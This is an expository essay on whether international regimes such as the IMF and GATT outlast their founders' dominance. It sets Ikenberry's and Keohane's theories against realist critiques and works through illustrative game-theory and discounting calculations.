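# Do International Regimes Outlast the Dominance of the States That Found Them?

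## What it means for a regime to outlast its founder

In 1944, at Bretton Woods in New Hampshire, the United States and 43 allies agreed to hold their currencies at fixed rates against gold or the dollar and created the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to oversee those rates. The fixed rates collapsed in the early 1970s, but the IMF continued to operate. In October 2026, more than fifty years later, it was holding its annual meetings in Bangkok and had just raised its forecast of world growth for the year to 3.1%, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026).

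Leading states have founded many arrangements of this kind, usually when a war or a technical lead had put them far ahead of other states. The victors over Napoleon did so in 1815, the victors of the First World War in 1919, and the United States, on a larger scale, in the 1940s. Such leads shrink over time, and scholars of international relations have asked whether the arrangements end with them since the 1970s, when American predominance first seemed to be slipping. The IMF's history doesn't offer a simple answer, because one conference produced both a system that ended within thirty years and an organisation that still operates.

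### Regimes, founders and hegemons

An international regime is the set of rules, procedures and shared expectations that govern one area of relations between states, such as trade, exchange rates or the treatment of diplomats. It may or may not have a formal organisation. The usual academic definition comes from the American political scientist Stephen Krasner, whose *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982) describes regimes as "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge". Principles are beliefs about how the world works and what is right. Norms are general rights and obligations, rules are specific instructions and prohibitions, and decision-making procedures are the ways members reach collective choices.

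The Bretton Woods arrangements had principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures. Their designers believed that stable currencies help trade (a principle) and that no country should devalue to gain at its neighbours' expense (a norm). Under the rules, a member could change its exchange rate only in a case of "fundamental disequilibrium". *From the History Books* (Ghosh, 2021) describes this rule and the official gold price of $35 an ounce. Members made decisions in the International Monetary Fund by weighted voting.

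Krasner argued that a regime changes internally but survives if states alter its rules and procedures while keeping its principles and norms. If they abandon the principles and norms, the regime has ended or been replaced by another. A regime can also weaken when states' practice drifts from what they profess. His example was the protection of diplomats. Governments that bug embassies or give their spies diplomatic cover weaken the regime, but by doing so in secret they acknowledge that the norm still stands. When groups with the Iranian government's approval seized American diplomats, they challenged the norm itself.

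Whether a regime seems to have survived depends heavily on how loosely one describes its norm. Haggard and Simmons (1987), in *Theories of International Regimes*, show this with trade. Some scholars held that the import restrictions and industrial subsidies of the 1970s had undermined the premises of the trade regime. John Ruggie thought these measures fitted the regime's real norm, which he called embedded liberalism, meaning open markets with room for governments to cushion their citizens against the dislocation that markets cause. Haggard and Simmons reply that it is very hard to imagine any state abandoning such an accommodating norm, so scholars who define the regime this way will tend to find continuity. A fair test of any regime's survival therefore needs a norm narrow enough for a state to break.

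Krasner required a regime to be more than a temporary arrangement that changes with every shift in power or interests. Taken strictly, this would also settle the argument by definition, because any arrangement that fell with its founder would never have been a regime. It is better to decide at the founding whether a regime exists, from the rules and the expectations around them, and to leave its later fate open. Susan Strange, the sharpest critic in the volume that Krasner edited, argued that the arrangements scholars call regimes are "only too easily upset" once bargaining power or perceived national interest changes, which is an empirical claim and could be right.

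Here, a founder is the leading state whose power and resources were decisive in setting up a regime. A hegemon is a state with enough power over others to make and uphold the main rules of an international order. The United States was both in 1944, but a founder need not be a hegemon, because a state may have the money or technology that one field needs without being able to write the rules in every other field.

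Relative decline is a fall in a state's share of total power or output. The state's own power or output may still be growing, and United States output has grown a great deal since 1945.

### The organisation, the rules and the function

An organisation is easy to observe because it has members, staff, a budget and an address. Rules are harder to observe, since one has to find out both what states promised and whether they keep those promises. The function is the service that states get from the arrangement, such as steady exchange rates, emergency loans or open markets for exports, regardless of who supplies it.

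Any of these can last without the others. At the IMF, the organisation survived but its central rule, fixed exchange rates, did not. The Fund still collects a quota from each member (a capital subscription) and still lends, but many borrowers no longer have a fixed rate to defend. The textbook chapter *Case Study: The Breakup of the Bretton Woods System* explains that they often turn to the Fund when they cannot keep up payments on their international debts. So at least part of its function changed too. Krasner, following the political economist Benjamin Cohen, saw continuity in lending through the 1970s because, although private banks had become far more important as lenders, the norm remained that countries in difficulty should get finance under control and on conditions. On that reading, the Fund housed two regimes, one for exchange rates and one for lending to countries short of foreign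 currency, and only the first ended.

In trade, the reverse happened, and a function continued without the organisation meant to perform it. The economist Maurice Obstfeld recounts in *From the Postwar World Economy to the Modern World Economy, 1973–2023* that the United States refused to ratify the charter of a planned International Trade Organization. Governments instead negotiated for nearly five decades under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), intended as a provisional forum.

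Of the three, the survival of an organisation is the weakest evidence that a regime has lasted, because staff and buildings can remain long after members have stopped taking the rules seriously. Haggard and Simmons measure a regime's strength by compliance, above all when complying goes against a state's short-term interest. They also warn against a single verdict. In the 1970s states broke some GATT provisions more openly, which weakened the trade regime, but they also extended it to new subjects through codes negotiated in the Tokyo Round.

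A regime can last too long, so its survival is not a measure of its merit. Haggard and Simmons point out that governments' commitments to defend their fixed exchange rates in the late 1960s produced chaos in the currency markets.

### How a founder's dominance ends

The slowest way for a founder to lose its dominance is for other states to grow faster. The founder may be richer than ever and still carry a burden it took on when it was much larger relative to them. It probably still wants the regime, but the bargaining changes because the states that have gained ground can ask for more votes or build a regime of their own.

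A founder can also lose its power outright, through defeat, bankruptcy or collapse. The Warsaw Pact and Comecon, the military and economic organisations of the Soviet bloc, dissolved in 1991 as the Soviet Union fell apart. Their members had stayed largely because Moscow could force them to, and little else held the organisations together once it no longer could.

A founder may also keep its power but stop supporting the regime. This may well be harder on the regime than the founder's gradual decline, because a state that is still strong can withhold money that nobody else is ready to replace, obstruct decisions from the inside, and put pressure on members who try to carry on without it.

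Real cases mix these. By 1971 the United States was in relative decline. Foreign governments held claims on it well beyond its stock of gold, and its manufacturers faced growing competition from Europe and Japan. But it still had the world's largest economy by a wide margin when President Nixon announced, without warning his allies, that it would no longer exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold. Obstfeld sees this as a new willingness to cut back on international public goods (benefits that other countries enjoy whether or not they pay for them) once the cost at home grew too high. He adds that American cooperation through the IMF continued. A simple account of American decline would leave out both the founder's decision to stop supporting a rule and its continued support for the organisation.

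Whether the founder lost power or lost interest also matters for theory. John Ikenberry explains why a leading state would bind itself, and Robert Keohane explains why a regime could survive a weaker leader. Both write mainly about founders whose relative power fades, so neither argument automatically applies to a founder that is still strong but has lost interest.

### How far the American share has fallen

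Economic output is a rough measure of power because it leaves out armies, alliances and control of key technologies. But it is the most convenient measure of how much a founder has to spend and how much other states need its market.

The figures for the end of the Second World War are poor. John Hope Bryant (2008), an American businessman, gives the United States 46% of the world economy but cites no source, while the data site GeoRank puts the post-war peak at 40%. These figures support little more than a rough range of two fifths to a half. For 1970, GZERO Media (2017), citing the World Bank, gives 36.4%. A different compilation, reposted in Stonenews.eu's *The World's Largest Economies, Sized by GDP, 1970-2020*, gives nearly one third, so the 1970 estimate also varies by several points depending on the dataset.

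Current figures are more reliable, but there are two versions. One converts each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates, and the other uses purchasing power parity (PPP), which corrects for differences in price levels. The PPP shares for 2025 come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The market-rate shares for 2026 are based on IMF projections of $31.8 trillion for the United States, $20.7 trillion for China and $123.6 trillion for the world, reported in Bursa's *Advanced and large emerging economies to dominate world economy rankings in 2026* (2026).

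| Share of world output | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| About 1945, rough estimates | 40–46% | – |
| 1970, market rates | 33–36% | – |
| 2026, market rates (projection) | about 26% | about 17% |
| 2025, purchasing power parity | 14.6% | 19.6% |

The two versions differ because a dollar buys more in a country where prices are low. WIFO's *GDP per capita at purchasing-power parity by economy* explains that PPP conversion compares the price of the same basket of goods in each country with its price in the United States. American output therefore stays at roughly $31 trillion, while China's about doubles, to some $41 trillion in 2025. The IMF's world total rises from $118 trillion to $210 trillion, so the American share shrinks. PPP is the better guide to how much a country produces, but market rates better reflect what it can pay for abroad, including loans to other governments and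 contributions to international bodies. Market rates probably deserve more weight in judging who can sustain a regime.

On that measure, the American share fell steeply and then stopped falling. GZERO Media's series puts it at 24.6% in 2016, a little below the projection for 2026. At PPP, the American share has continued to fall slowly over the past decade. The World Bank's *ICP 2021* put it at 15.5% in 2021 and China's at 18.9%.

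It also matters which states gain as the founder's share falls. A reader commenting on the Dupuy Institute's *U.S. versus The World (GDP)* (2018) estimated that American output was 42% of Europe's in 1937, 68% in 1950 and 63% in 1990. The calculation is informal, but it suggests that the United States kept most of what it had gained on Europe through the war. China's share of world output at market exchange rates rose from 4% in 1960 to 16.3% in 2019, according to Visual Capitalist. A regime is strained differently when its founder loses share to an ally inside it than when the founder loses the same share to a state that stood outside it for decades.

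### What would count as outlasting

Anyone who claims a regime outlasted its founder's dominance has to show that the dominance ended, say what survived (the organisation, the rules or the function), and give some reason to think it would not have survived anyway.

The opening condition is stricter than it looks. The United States no longer has two fifths of world output, but at market rates it still has the largest economy by a wide margin. The regimes of the 1940s have therefore outlasted its exceptional initial share but not, by this measure, its primacy. The most recent founder that clearly lost first place is Britain. To find a lead that disappeared altogether, we have to look at narrower fields than the world economy.

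Most of the disagreement is about what states would have done without the regime. Krasner pictured regimes as standing between the basic causes of state behaviour, chiefly power and interests, and the behaviour itself. If power shifts and states go on behaving as before, the regime may be the reason, or their interests may not have changed and they would have done the same without any treaty. Robert Jervis, whose argument Krasner reports, gave the example of restraint in limited wars. In Korea the combatants kept to rules such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries, but they did so out of short-term calculation, and their conduct changed as interests and power did. Compliance is poor evidence of an institution's strength when no state loses anything by complying. It is better evidence when a state complied to its own disadvantage, or stayed in the regime despite having a workable alternative.

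The same caution applies to regimes that ended. Nixon made the decision to end fixed exchange rates, but Obstfeld doubts that the choice of president made much difference in the long run. He suspects that if Hubert Humphrey had won the 1968 election, the system might have changed differently and at another pace, but exchange rates fifty years later would have looked much as they do now. If he is right, deeper economic and political pressures would have ended the rule anyway, and the founder's withdrawal determined only when and how it ended.

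## Why a leading state would bind itself: Ikenberry's argument

A state that has just won a major war can often get its way without promising anything, yet some victors have made elaborate promises. The United States came out of the Second World War further ahead of other states than any earlier victor, and it built more international institutions than any of them had. In *After Victory*, the American political scientist John Ikenberry (2001) tries to explain why a state at the height of its power would do this. His is probably the best-known account of the institutional bargain, in which a leading state accepts limits on its power and weaker states accept the order it proposes.

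### The bargain

Ikenberry treats victory in war as a windfall of power. The winner can dominate by pressing its advantage in every dispute over who gets what, withdraw and leave others to settle the peace, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that other states support.

Building an order appeals most to a leader that expects its advantage to fade. In *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters by Jervis, Nau and Schweller, the political scientist Henry Nau quotes Ikenberry's description of the leading state as initially "sitting on a declining power base". The state's bargaining position may never be as good again, so this is the time to write rules that will still favour it when it is weaker.

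Weaker states fear that a leading state will dominate them or abandon them. They therefore want it to promise both restraint and commitment, but they have little reason to believe a promise from a state strong enough to break it. The leader makes the promise believable by joining institutions that give the others a say in its decisions and are hard for it to leave. In return, the weaker states accept the order and stop looking for ways to resist it.

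The leader gives up some of what it could have taken, but it has to threaten, bribe and punish other states less when they think the rules are legitimate. The order should also last longer, because its members will be less eager to overturn it when the leader weakens.

Ikenberry acknowledges that if the weaker states also expect the leader to decline, they could refuse to commit themselves now and wait for better terms. His answer rests on how unequal the states are after a very destructive war, when the leader can give up short-term gains for long-term ones and the others need money and protection too urgently to wait. The bargain is therefore harder to strike when the leader's advantage is small or likely to be brief. A leader in that position has the most reason to want an agreement, but the others lose little by holding out.

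### Three kinds of order

Ikenberry distinguishes three kinds of international order by what keeps power in check. In a balance-of-power order, states check one another by arming themselves or forming temporary alliances, and they avoid binding commitments. In a hegemonic order, one state organises relations among the rest through rewards and threats. In a constitutional order, agreed rules and institutions limit what any state, including the strongest, can do with an advantage.

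Ikenberry says a constitutional order limits "the returns to power", and compares it with domestic politics. The loser of an election in a constitutional state accepts the result because the winner's power is limited and the loser can try again. International institutions would have a similar effect if a state could lose a trade dispute or an argument about strategy without fearing for its independence.

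The three types of order imply different outcomes when the founder declines. A hegemonic order should weaken with the hegemon, because it rests on resources that the hegemon no longer has. A constitutional order could survive, because its members have their own reasons to keep it. But these are pure types, and Ikenberry says that no settlement fits the constitutional model completely. He finds traces of it in the settlement of 1815 and much more among the industrial democracies after 1945. The Western order after 1945 had both a hegemon and strong institutions, so either could explain why it lasted.

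An order is constitutional only to the extent that its institutions limit the leading state, regardless of how many institutions it has. Nau points out that the Soviet Union used institutions extensively in the Warsaw Pact, and that they did not make the Soviet empire a constitutional order.

### What makes an institution binding

The simplest way to limit a leader is to give other members a voice through regular meetings, votes and shared procedures. Weaker states can then find out what the leader intends and object before it acts. This makes surprises less likely, though it doesn't give weaker states a veto.

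Institutions also make it harder for states to leave. Glaser (2019), although a critic of the theory, accepts part of this. A developed alliance or trade organisation takes time, money and political effort to create, so a member that dislikes it cannot quickly replace it with a better one. In the short term it can only follow the rules or break them. Glaser adds that a sufficiently powerful state may be able to revise the order over a longer period.

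When states plan together for years, they also change what each can do alone. The political scientist Robert Jervis gives the example of Germany, which has no nuclear weapons. He thinks this is largely because NATO and its Nuclear Planning Group, where allies discuss nuclear strategy, earlier met many of West Germany's needs for security and status. A later German government that wanted to act alone would lack the capabilities its predecessors chose not to build.

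Finally, an institution can become more valuable as people adapt to it, which Ikenberry calls increasing returns. In Jervis's account of the GATT trade agreement, for example, lower tariffs increased trade, more trade increased domestic support for further opening, and governments grew used to a mild form of international adjudication. This prepared the way for the stronger World Trade Organization. Of the ways an institution can bind states, this one matters most for whether a regime outlasts its founder, because it depends much more on what all the members have invested than on the founder's strength. The process can also reverse, since the firms and workers who lose from imports can organise too.

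Ikenberry thinks democracies can bind themselves more credibly than other states. Their debates are public, so foreign governments can follow a decision as it takes shape and lobby the people making it. Power is also divided, which makes it harder for one person to reverse a commitment suddenly. He contrasts democracies with Russia under Tsar Alexander I, whose personal and eccentric foreign policy made Russian commitments hard to rely on in 1815.

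Divided power can also stop a democracy from making a promise, as it did in the United States in 1919. Ikenberry blames that failure mainly on President Wilson's stubbornness and on missed opportunities, which seems a little generous to the theory. Schweller adds that knowing a country is a democracy is little help in predicting what it will want. The United States was a democracy throughout, but it was protectionist before 1934 and promoted free trade after 1945.

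### When restraint pays: an illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on time. Suppose a leader will be dominant for 10 years and much weaker for the following 20. If it dominates the others, it gains 10 a year while it is strong and 2 a year afterwards, when they no longer have to put up with it. If it restrains itself, it gains 7 a year while it is strong and 5 a year afterwards, because the others keep to the order.

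Domination brings the leader 100 over the first 10 years and 40 over the next 20, for a total of 140, while restraint brings 70 and then 100, for a total of 170. Restraint therefore brings 3 less a year than domination for the first 10 years and 3 more a year for the next 20.

Governments usually care more about gains now than gains later. A leading state that discounts the future by 5% a year values 105 next year the same as 100 today. At a discount rate of 3%, restraint is worth about 115 in today's terms and domination about 107. At 7%, restraint is worth about 76 and domination about 81. The two are equal at roughly 4.9%, so a leading state with a higher discount rate gains more by dominating.

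The result depends heavily on how long the dominant period lasts. The table keeps the same yearly gains and the same total of 30 years.

| Years of dominance | Total from domination | Total from restraint | Restraint wins if the discount rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 160 | about 14.5% |
| 10 | 140 | 170 | about 4.9% |
| 15 | 180 | 180 | never (equal at 0%) |
| 20 | 220 | 190 | never |

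Even a fairly impatient leader should choose restraint with only 5 years of dominance ahead, but restraint is never the better choice with 15 or more. In practice, the choice depends on how long the leader expects dominance to last, so a government that wrongly believes its lead will last has no reason to bargain. A president who expects to leave office in four years may also see only the sacrifice, whatever the country would gain later.

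The example also assumes that the order survives the leader's decline, so that restraint still yields 5 a year afterward. Suppose instead that the order may collapse at that point and leave the leader with 2 a year. In the 10-year case with no discounting, restraint is then the better choice only if the order has a better than even chance of surviving. At a discount rate of 3%, the chance has to be above about 77%. A rational founder therefore has reason to bind itself only if it has some confidence that its regime will outlast its dominance.

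### Whether institutions can restrain the strongest member

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, called Ikenberry's book a "hugely successful first step" but doubted its central idea. Schweller is a realist, a member of the school that explains relations between states mainly by their power. In a passage that Nau quotes, he argues that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". On this view, institutions are least able to restrain the state that most needs restraining, because an institution that the strong state controls can bind weaker members but will hardly bind that state, and an independent institution lacks the power to bind it.

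Glaser lists Schweller's examples of the United States acting against its allies' wishes or without consulting them. Eisenhower refused to support Britain and France in the Suez crisis, Kennedy adopted a new nuclear strategy that the allies opposed, and Nixon opened relations with China without consulting Japan. Glaser concedes that one could argue these cases don't address the core of the theory, which is the weaker states' wish to protect themselves directly from the leader. But the cases show that having a voice in American decisions did not always get the allies consulted.

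Jervis concedes that institutions are too weak to stop a major power whose leaders have decided to break the rules. In his view, they have their effect earlier, by shaping habits, creating constituencies inside governments and influencing what leaders come to want. In 1981, for example, Mikhail Suslov, the Soviet Communist Party's chief ideologist, argued against armed intervention in Poland because the Soviet Union had done so much "work for peace" that it could no longer change its position. Still, Jervis thinks America's power and insularity let it resist much of this influence, so he finds Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry.

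An influence this gradual is hard to disprove, because its defenders can always reply that states would have broken the rules more often without the institution. Schweller suggests a test. If institutions shape what states want, members should break the rules less often over time, even while the hegemon declines. If they break them more often and the hegemon is clearly in decline, the institutions probably never had much effect of their own. The second half of the test applies only when the hegemon has declined. If a founder is still strong but stops supporting its rules, its violations are evidence against the claim that institutions bind the leader, but they don't show how the other members would behave under a weaker leader.

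Ikenberry's best evidence against the realists comes from after the Cold War. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry (1998) argued that multilateral alliances had kept their influence once the Soviet threat was gone, contrary to what many realists had expected, because binding institutions and American restraint held the order together. He treats this restraint as partial. In *After Victory* he says that the United States tried to lock other states in while leaving itself as free as possible, but that the institutions still set some limits on it.

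Schweller explains the same events without binding. He argues that because the United States had little history of imperial expansion and the allies trusted its intentions, they did not form a coalition against it. On this view, the institutions lasted because the democracies were already at peace with one another. Both explanations fit the 1990s. A better test would be a period when allies stopped trusting American intentions while the institutions stayed in place. The allies should remain fairly calm if the institutions had been reassuring them, but start making other arrangements if they had been relying on trust.

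### Whether power and interests explain enough

Charles Glaser, a professor at George Washington University, agrees with Schweller that binding fails when the stakes are high. Breaking an agreement damages a state's reputation, but a large enough gain will outweigh that damage, especially since the gain comes now and the damage comes later. In the worked example, a restrained leader at the end of its 10 dominant years would lose 3 a year for the next 20 years by breaking the order. That is 60 in total, or about 37 in present value at a discount rate of 5%. The order can restrain the leader in any dispute worth less than about 37, but the leader should break the rules when a dispute is worth more. Glaser stresses that weaker states need protection most in these high-stakes disputes.

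He offers post-war West Germany as a test of whether states trusted binding when they needed it. Some American officials, including the diplomat George Kennan, favoured a European institution without the United States. British and French leaders opposed this and wanted American power in Europe as well, because they feared that a recovered and rearmed West Germany would be too strong for such an institution to restrain. This is good evidence that institutions alone did not reassure them. But NATO, which they ended up with, was also an institution, so the case doesn't show that American power would have been enough without one.

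Glaser then argues that weak states join a powerful ally out of self-interest, even if institutions cannot protect them from it. The ally may protect them from a greater danger, their alternatives may be worse, and they may have good reason to think the ally doesn't want to exploit them. Western Europe feared the Soviet Union and saw that the United States had long been reluctant to involve itself in European security. For Glaser, these interests are enough to explain the alliance's cohesion without a theory of binding. He also doubts that the allies deferred to American authority as legitimate, since Washington complained for decades about their low defence spending and sometimes threatened to withdraw to stop them from acquiring nuclear weapons.

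Glaser's account is simpler and probably better explains why states join, but it seems less complete on why they stay. An alliance that rests on a shared threat should loosen when the threat disappears, unless the members have found another reason to keep it. *After Victory* suggests that years of working within shared institutions may have created that reason, through joint planning and the difficulty of leaving. Glaser can reply that the members' interests continued to match, and neither side can easily show what those interests would have been without the institutions.

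### Whether a liberal order undermines itself

John Mearsheimer, another realist, argued in 2019 that a liberal order's success undermines it. Only a liberal state without serious rivals can build one, and such a state is tempted to spread democracy abroad, which provokes nationalist resistance and leads to failed wars. Open markets and migration turn many voters at home against the order. Open trade also helps other countries grow, and it helped China become strong enough to end the American predominance on which, in his view, the order depended. If he is right, increasing returns give an incomplete account, because the order also produces opponents as it grows.

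The Iraq War of 2003 is central to this dispute. In *Realism, Liberalism and the Iraq War*, Deudney and Ikenberry describe and reject the realist critics' view that the war resulted from liberal ambitions to transform oppressive regimes, which the United States was free to pursue once the Soviet Union had gone. But even if liberal ideas did not cause the war, it is awkward for Ikenberry's argument. The United States invaded without the approval of the United Nations Security Council and over the objections of France and Germany. The institutions therefore failed to restrain it on a question of war, as Schweller would have predicted. France and Germany nonetheless stayed in NATO and did not form a military coalition against the United States. This fits Ikenberry's view that the order was hard to leave, but it also fits Schweller's explanation from trust.

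Ikenberry also replies that liberal internationalism is older than American hegemony and has roots in nineteenth-century ideas about open trade and common rules, so parts of it could outlive American leadership. This supports the survival of the ideas more than that of any particular institution, since states could still believe in open trade while letting the organisation that manages it decay.

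*Reflections on After Victory* (Ikenberry 2019) revisits the book's argument in light of the Iraq War, the rise of China and what Ikenberry called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-1945 order. He has conceded that his early claims about continuity after 1989 were too strong. Under the original theory, the leader should value the order more as its advantage fades. A government that turns against the order while the country is still strong has effectively redone the worked example with a lower figure for restraint, and no treaty clause can stop it.

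## Why a regime could survive a weaker leader: Keohane's argument

In Ikenberry's account, the leading state limits itself in the hope that the order will last after its advantage has faded. When Robert Keohane took up the question in the early 1980s, there was little reason for that hope under the prevailing theory, hegemonic stability theory. According to that theory, an open world economy needs one dominant state to hold it together, so its rules should weaken as that state does.

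### The claim that order needs a hegemon

The theory's classic case comes from the economist Charles Kindleberger's *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973). He argued that the slump was so deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. Some state had to keep its market open to other countries' unsold goods, lend when private lenders stopped, and supply cash in a panic. These services are international public goods, so every government would rather leave another to provide them. A very large state may gain so much from stability that it will bear the whole cost alone.

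Krasner made a similar claim about trade in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976). He expected trade to be most open when one state had far more economic power than the rest, and he thought the historical record largely supported him. Keohane looked back at the article in *Problematic Lucidity* and found support in only three of its six cases.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished two versions of the theory. In the benevolent version, the hegemon bears the burden of maintaining the regime and other states benefit, while in the coercive version it makes them contribute. The theory's supporters expected regimes to decay in both cases because a declining hegemon would be less able to bear that burden or enforce contributions.

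Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, agreed that American power had done much to create the post-war economic regimes, but denied that its decline had to undo them. He accepted, for the sake of argument, the realists' picture of governments as rational and self-interested, so that nobody could accuse him of assuming goodwill to explain cooperation.

### What a regime does for its members

Keohane built his explanation on an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. In one example, soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry next door. The laundry could dry its clothes indoors for $20,000, but the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry can offer it $15,000 to stop, and both come out ahead. By the same logic, states should be able to negotiate any arrangement that benefits them all, even without a hegemon.

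But Coase assumed clear legal rights, full information and bargaining without transaction costs, and governments have none of these. Keohane turned the argument around, reasoning that if agreements fail because these conditions are missing, governments have an incentive to build regimes that partly supply them.

A regime makes bargaining easier because its members already have a meeting place, a staff and a set of general rules. They don't have to settle the principles of trade again each time two of them quarrel over a tariff. Up to a point, each new subject is easier to add than the one before.

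A regime also supplies information. Keohane compared governments to buyers of used cars, who can't tell a good car from a bad one and so offer less for all of them. Owners of good cars then don't sell. Similarly, a government that can't judge another's intentions discounts the other's promises, so some agreements that would benefit both never happen. Shared rules give governments a standard for judging each other's conduct. Officials who work together for years learn still more, and sometimes see each other's supposedly confidential papers.

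Finally, a regime links issues. Keohane imagined a government whose nut and bolt manufacturers want protection from imports. A quota might be worthwhile on its own, but it would also break GATT rules, and the country could lose semiconductor sales abroad as a result.

Keohane attributed this restraint more to reputation than to formal punishment, because a government with a record of broken promises gets worse terms in later negotiations. He thought formal punishment explained little of it. By the early 1980s, GATT members had used its provisions for retaliation only once, and without effect.

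A hegemon can help with all of this, but members can hold meetings, share information and remember broken promises without one. Keohane also stressed that a regime may benefit its members at the expense of everyone else. Cartels, for example, use the same methods.

### When a promise holds without an enforcer

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, shows more exactly what the members need. Two governments have promised to keep their markets open. Each does best if it closes its own market while the other's stays open, but both do better with two open markets than with two closed ones. The model has four payoffs:

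- T, the temptation: what a government gets by cheating while the other keeps its promise
- R, the reward: what each gets when both keep their promises
- P, the punishment: what each gets when both cheat
- S, the "sucker" payoff: what a government gets by keeping its promise while the other cheats

Keohane used payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If two governments meet only once, each gains by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 2 instead of the 3 they would each get by cooperating.

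Governments usually expect to meet again. Suppose each keeps its promise until the other cheats, and never cooperates afterwards. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. (A discount rate of 5% a year gives a δ of about 0.95.) Keeping the promise is worth R in every round, or R/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating brings T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

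δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With Keohane's numbers, the threshold is one half, so a government would keep its word even if it valued next year's gains at half of this year's.

The condition does not require a hegemon. A hegemon can make the condition easier to meet by rewarding cooperation or punishing cheats, but so can other states that watch one another and respond. But meeting the condition only makes cooperation possible. Two governments that expect each other to cheat will both cheat, however patient they are.

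Monitoring matters because cheating pays for as long as it goes unnoticed. If the others take n rounds to find out, the cheat collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The table shows how impatient a government can be and still keep its promise, first with a temptation of 4 and then with a temptation of 8. (In the second case S has to fall to about −3, or the two governments would do better by taking turns to cheat.)

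| Years before the others notice | Highest discount rate, T = 4 | Highest discount rate, T = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 41% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 15% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 7% | 1.8% |

With the larger temptation, a government that discounts the future by 5% a year keeps its promise if the others would notice a breach within three years, but breaks it if they would take five. Monitoring can therefore determine whether a regime holds when the stakes are high, provided the members act on what they find.

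The condition also distinguishes a founder that has grown weaker from one that no longer wants the regime. P is what a government gets if cooperation ends, and a very strong state may do almost as well alone as it does in the regime. If its P is 2.8 and its other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.83. Decline could lower P and give the founder more reason to keep its promises. But if a government comes to believe that its country would do better without the regime, it sees P as higher than R, and neither patience nor monitoring will keep it in.

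### A small group in place of the hegemon

Regimes usually have more than two members, and the larger the group, the easier it is for one member to leave the costs to others. The economist Mancur Olson had argued that small groups can escape this problem because one member may gain enough to pay for everyone, or a few may watch each other closely enough to share the cost. Keohane noted that only seven leaders attended the economic summits of his day, and that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which brought together the rich industrial countries, had just 24 members. Snidal used this point against hegemonic stability theory, arguing that a small group could take over what the hegemon had been doing.

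In an invented example, a regime costs 100 a year to run and benefits five states whether or not they pay. It is worth 120 a year to the founder, 40 to each of three middle-sized states and 20 to a small one. The founder pays the whole cost because it still gains 20. Later the regime's value to the founder falls to 60, so the founder will no longer pay 100. The regime is still worth 200 a year to the five states together, twice what it costs.

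The founder and one middle-sized state could only break even, because the regime is worth 60 to the founder and 40 to the other state, and it costs 100. With two middle-sized partners, the founder could pay 40 and the partners 30 each, and all of them would gain. The three middle-sized states could also maintain the regime without the founder, because it is worth 120 to them together.

| Yearly gain after costs | Founder | Each middle-sized state | Small state |
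|---|---|---|---|
| Founder dominant, pays 100 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Founder weaker, pays 40; two middle-sized states pay 30 each | 20 | 10 if it pays, 40 if it doesn't | 20 |
| Three middle-sized states pay 33.3 each | 60 | 6.7 | 20 |

Under the shared arrangement, the weaker founder gains as much as it did when it was dominant and paid for everything. But it would gain 60 if the others paid, so it has a reason to hold out. Each middle-sized state would likewise rather gain 40 without paying than 10 or 6.7 after paying. All of them may wait for someone else to pay, so the regime could lapse even though every state wants it.

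Repetition helps here too. Suppose a state that stops paying enjoys one more year of the regime before the others also stop. A middle-sized state that shares the cost with the founder gains 10 in each year that it pays (R), 40 in the year it stops (T) and 0 in each year after that (P), so it keeps paying at any discount rate up to 33%. Without the founder, R falls to 6.7 and the limit falls to 20%. The regime is then more fragile, but reasonably patient governments could still sustain it.

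The problem shrinks further if members can shut out states that don't contribute. Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, lists three assumptions of hegemonic stability theory that critics had challenged, including that free trade is a public good. Keohane observed that only members of the IMF can borrow from it, and that GATT members could deny their lowest tariffs to a country that refused the rules. States that trade under common rules without the United States can use the same incentive. In the example, a middle-sized state that would otherwise lose access to the regime will readily contribute 30 to keep a benefit worth 40.

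The three middle-sized states have only 20 a year to spare, though. A founder that has simply become weaker would not reduce that margin, but one that is still powerful and wants the regime to fail could threaten them with tariffs or withdraw military help. If this raised their costs by more than 20 a year, they would give up. The small-group argument therefore applies much better to a founder in decline than to a hostile one.

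Snidal went further, arguing that a hegemon's decline could leave states better off than before. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation could survive the decline, but called Snidal's defence of this claim ill-founded and offered a different model to support it. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, claimed that a group of great powers had in fact replaced the United States as hegemon in the mid-1970s.

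### Why keeping a regime is easier than creating one

Keohane thought a small group of states could found a regime, but that this would be harder than sustaining one. Founders have to negotiate the rules before they have a regime to make negotiation easier. Once it exists, they have already spent the resources needed to build it and cannot recover them.

Money already spent on a regime is no reason to keep a bad one, but replacing it would require new spending. Suppose a better regime would save its members 10 a year indefinitely and cost 150 to negotiate. At a discount rate of 5%, the savings are worth 200 today, so the members should replace the old regime. At 10%, they are worth only 100, so the members should keep it. This effect, called lock-in, explains how a regime can persist even when every member would prefer somewhat different rules.

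Keohane also drew on the economist Oliver Williamson's model of an industry with a few firms. The firms can settle into frequent communication and cooperation, or into little of either, and it takes a large change in conditions to move them between the two. Conditions too poor to start cooperation may therefore be good enough to keep it going. If the same is true of states, a regime could survive under a distribution of power in which nobody could have founded it. It would also be very hard to rebuild if it collapsed.

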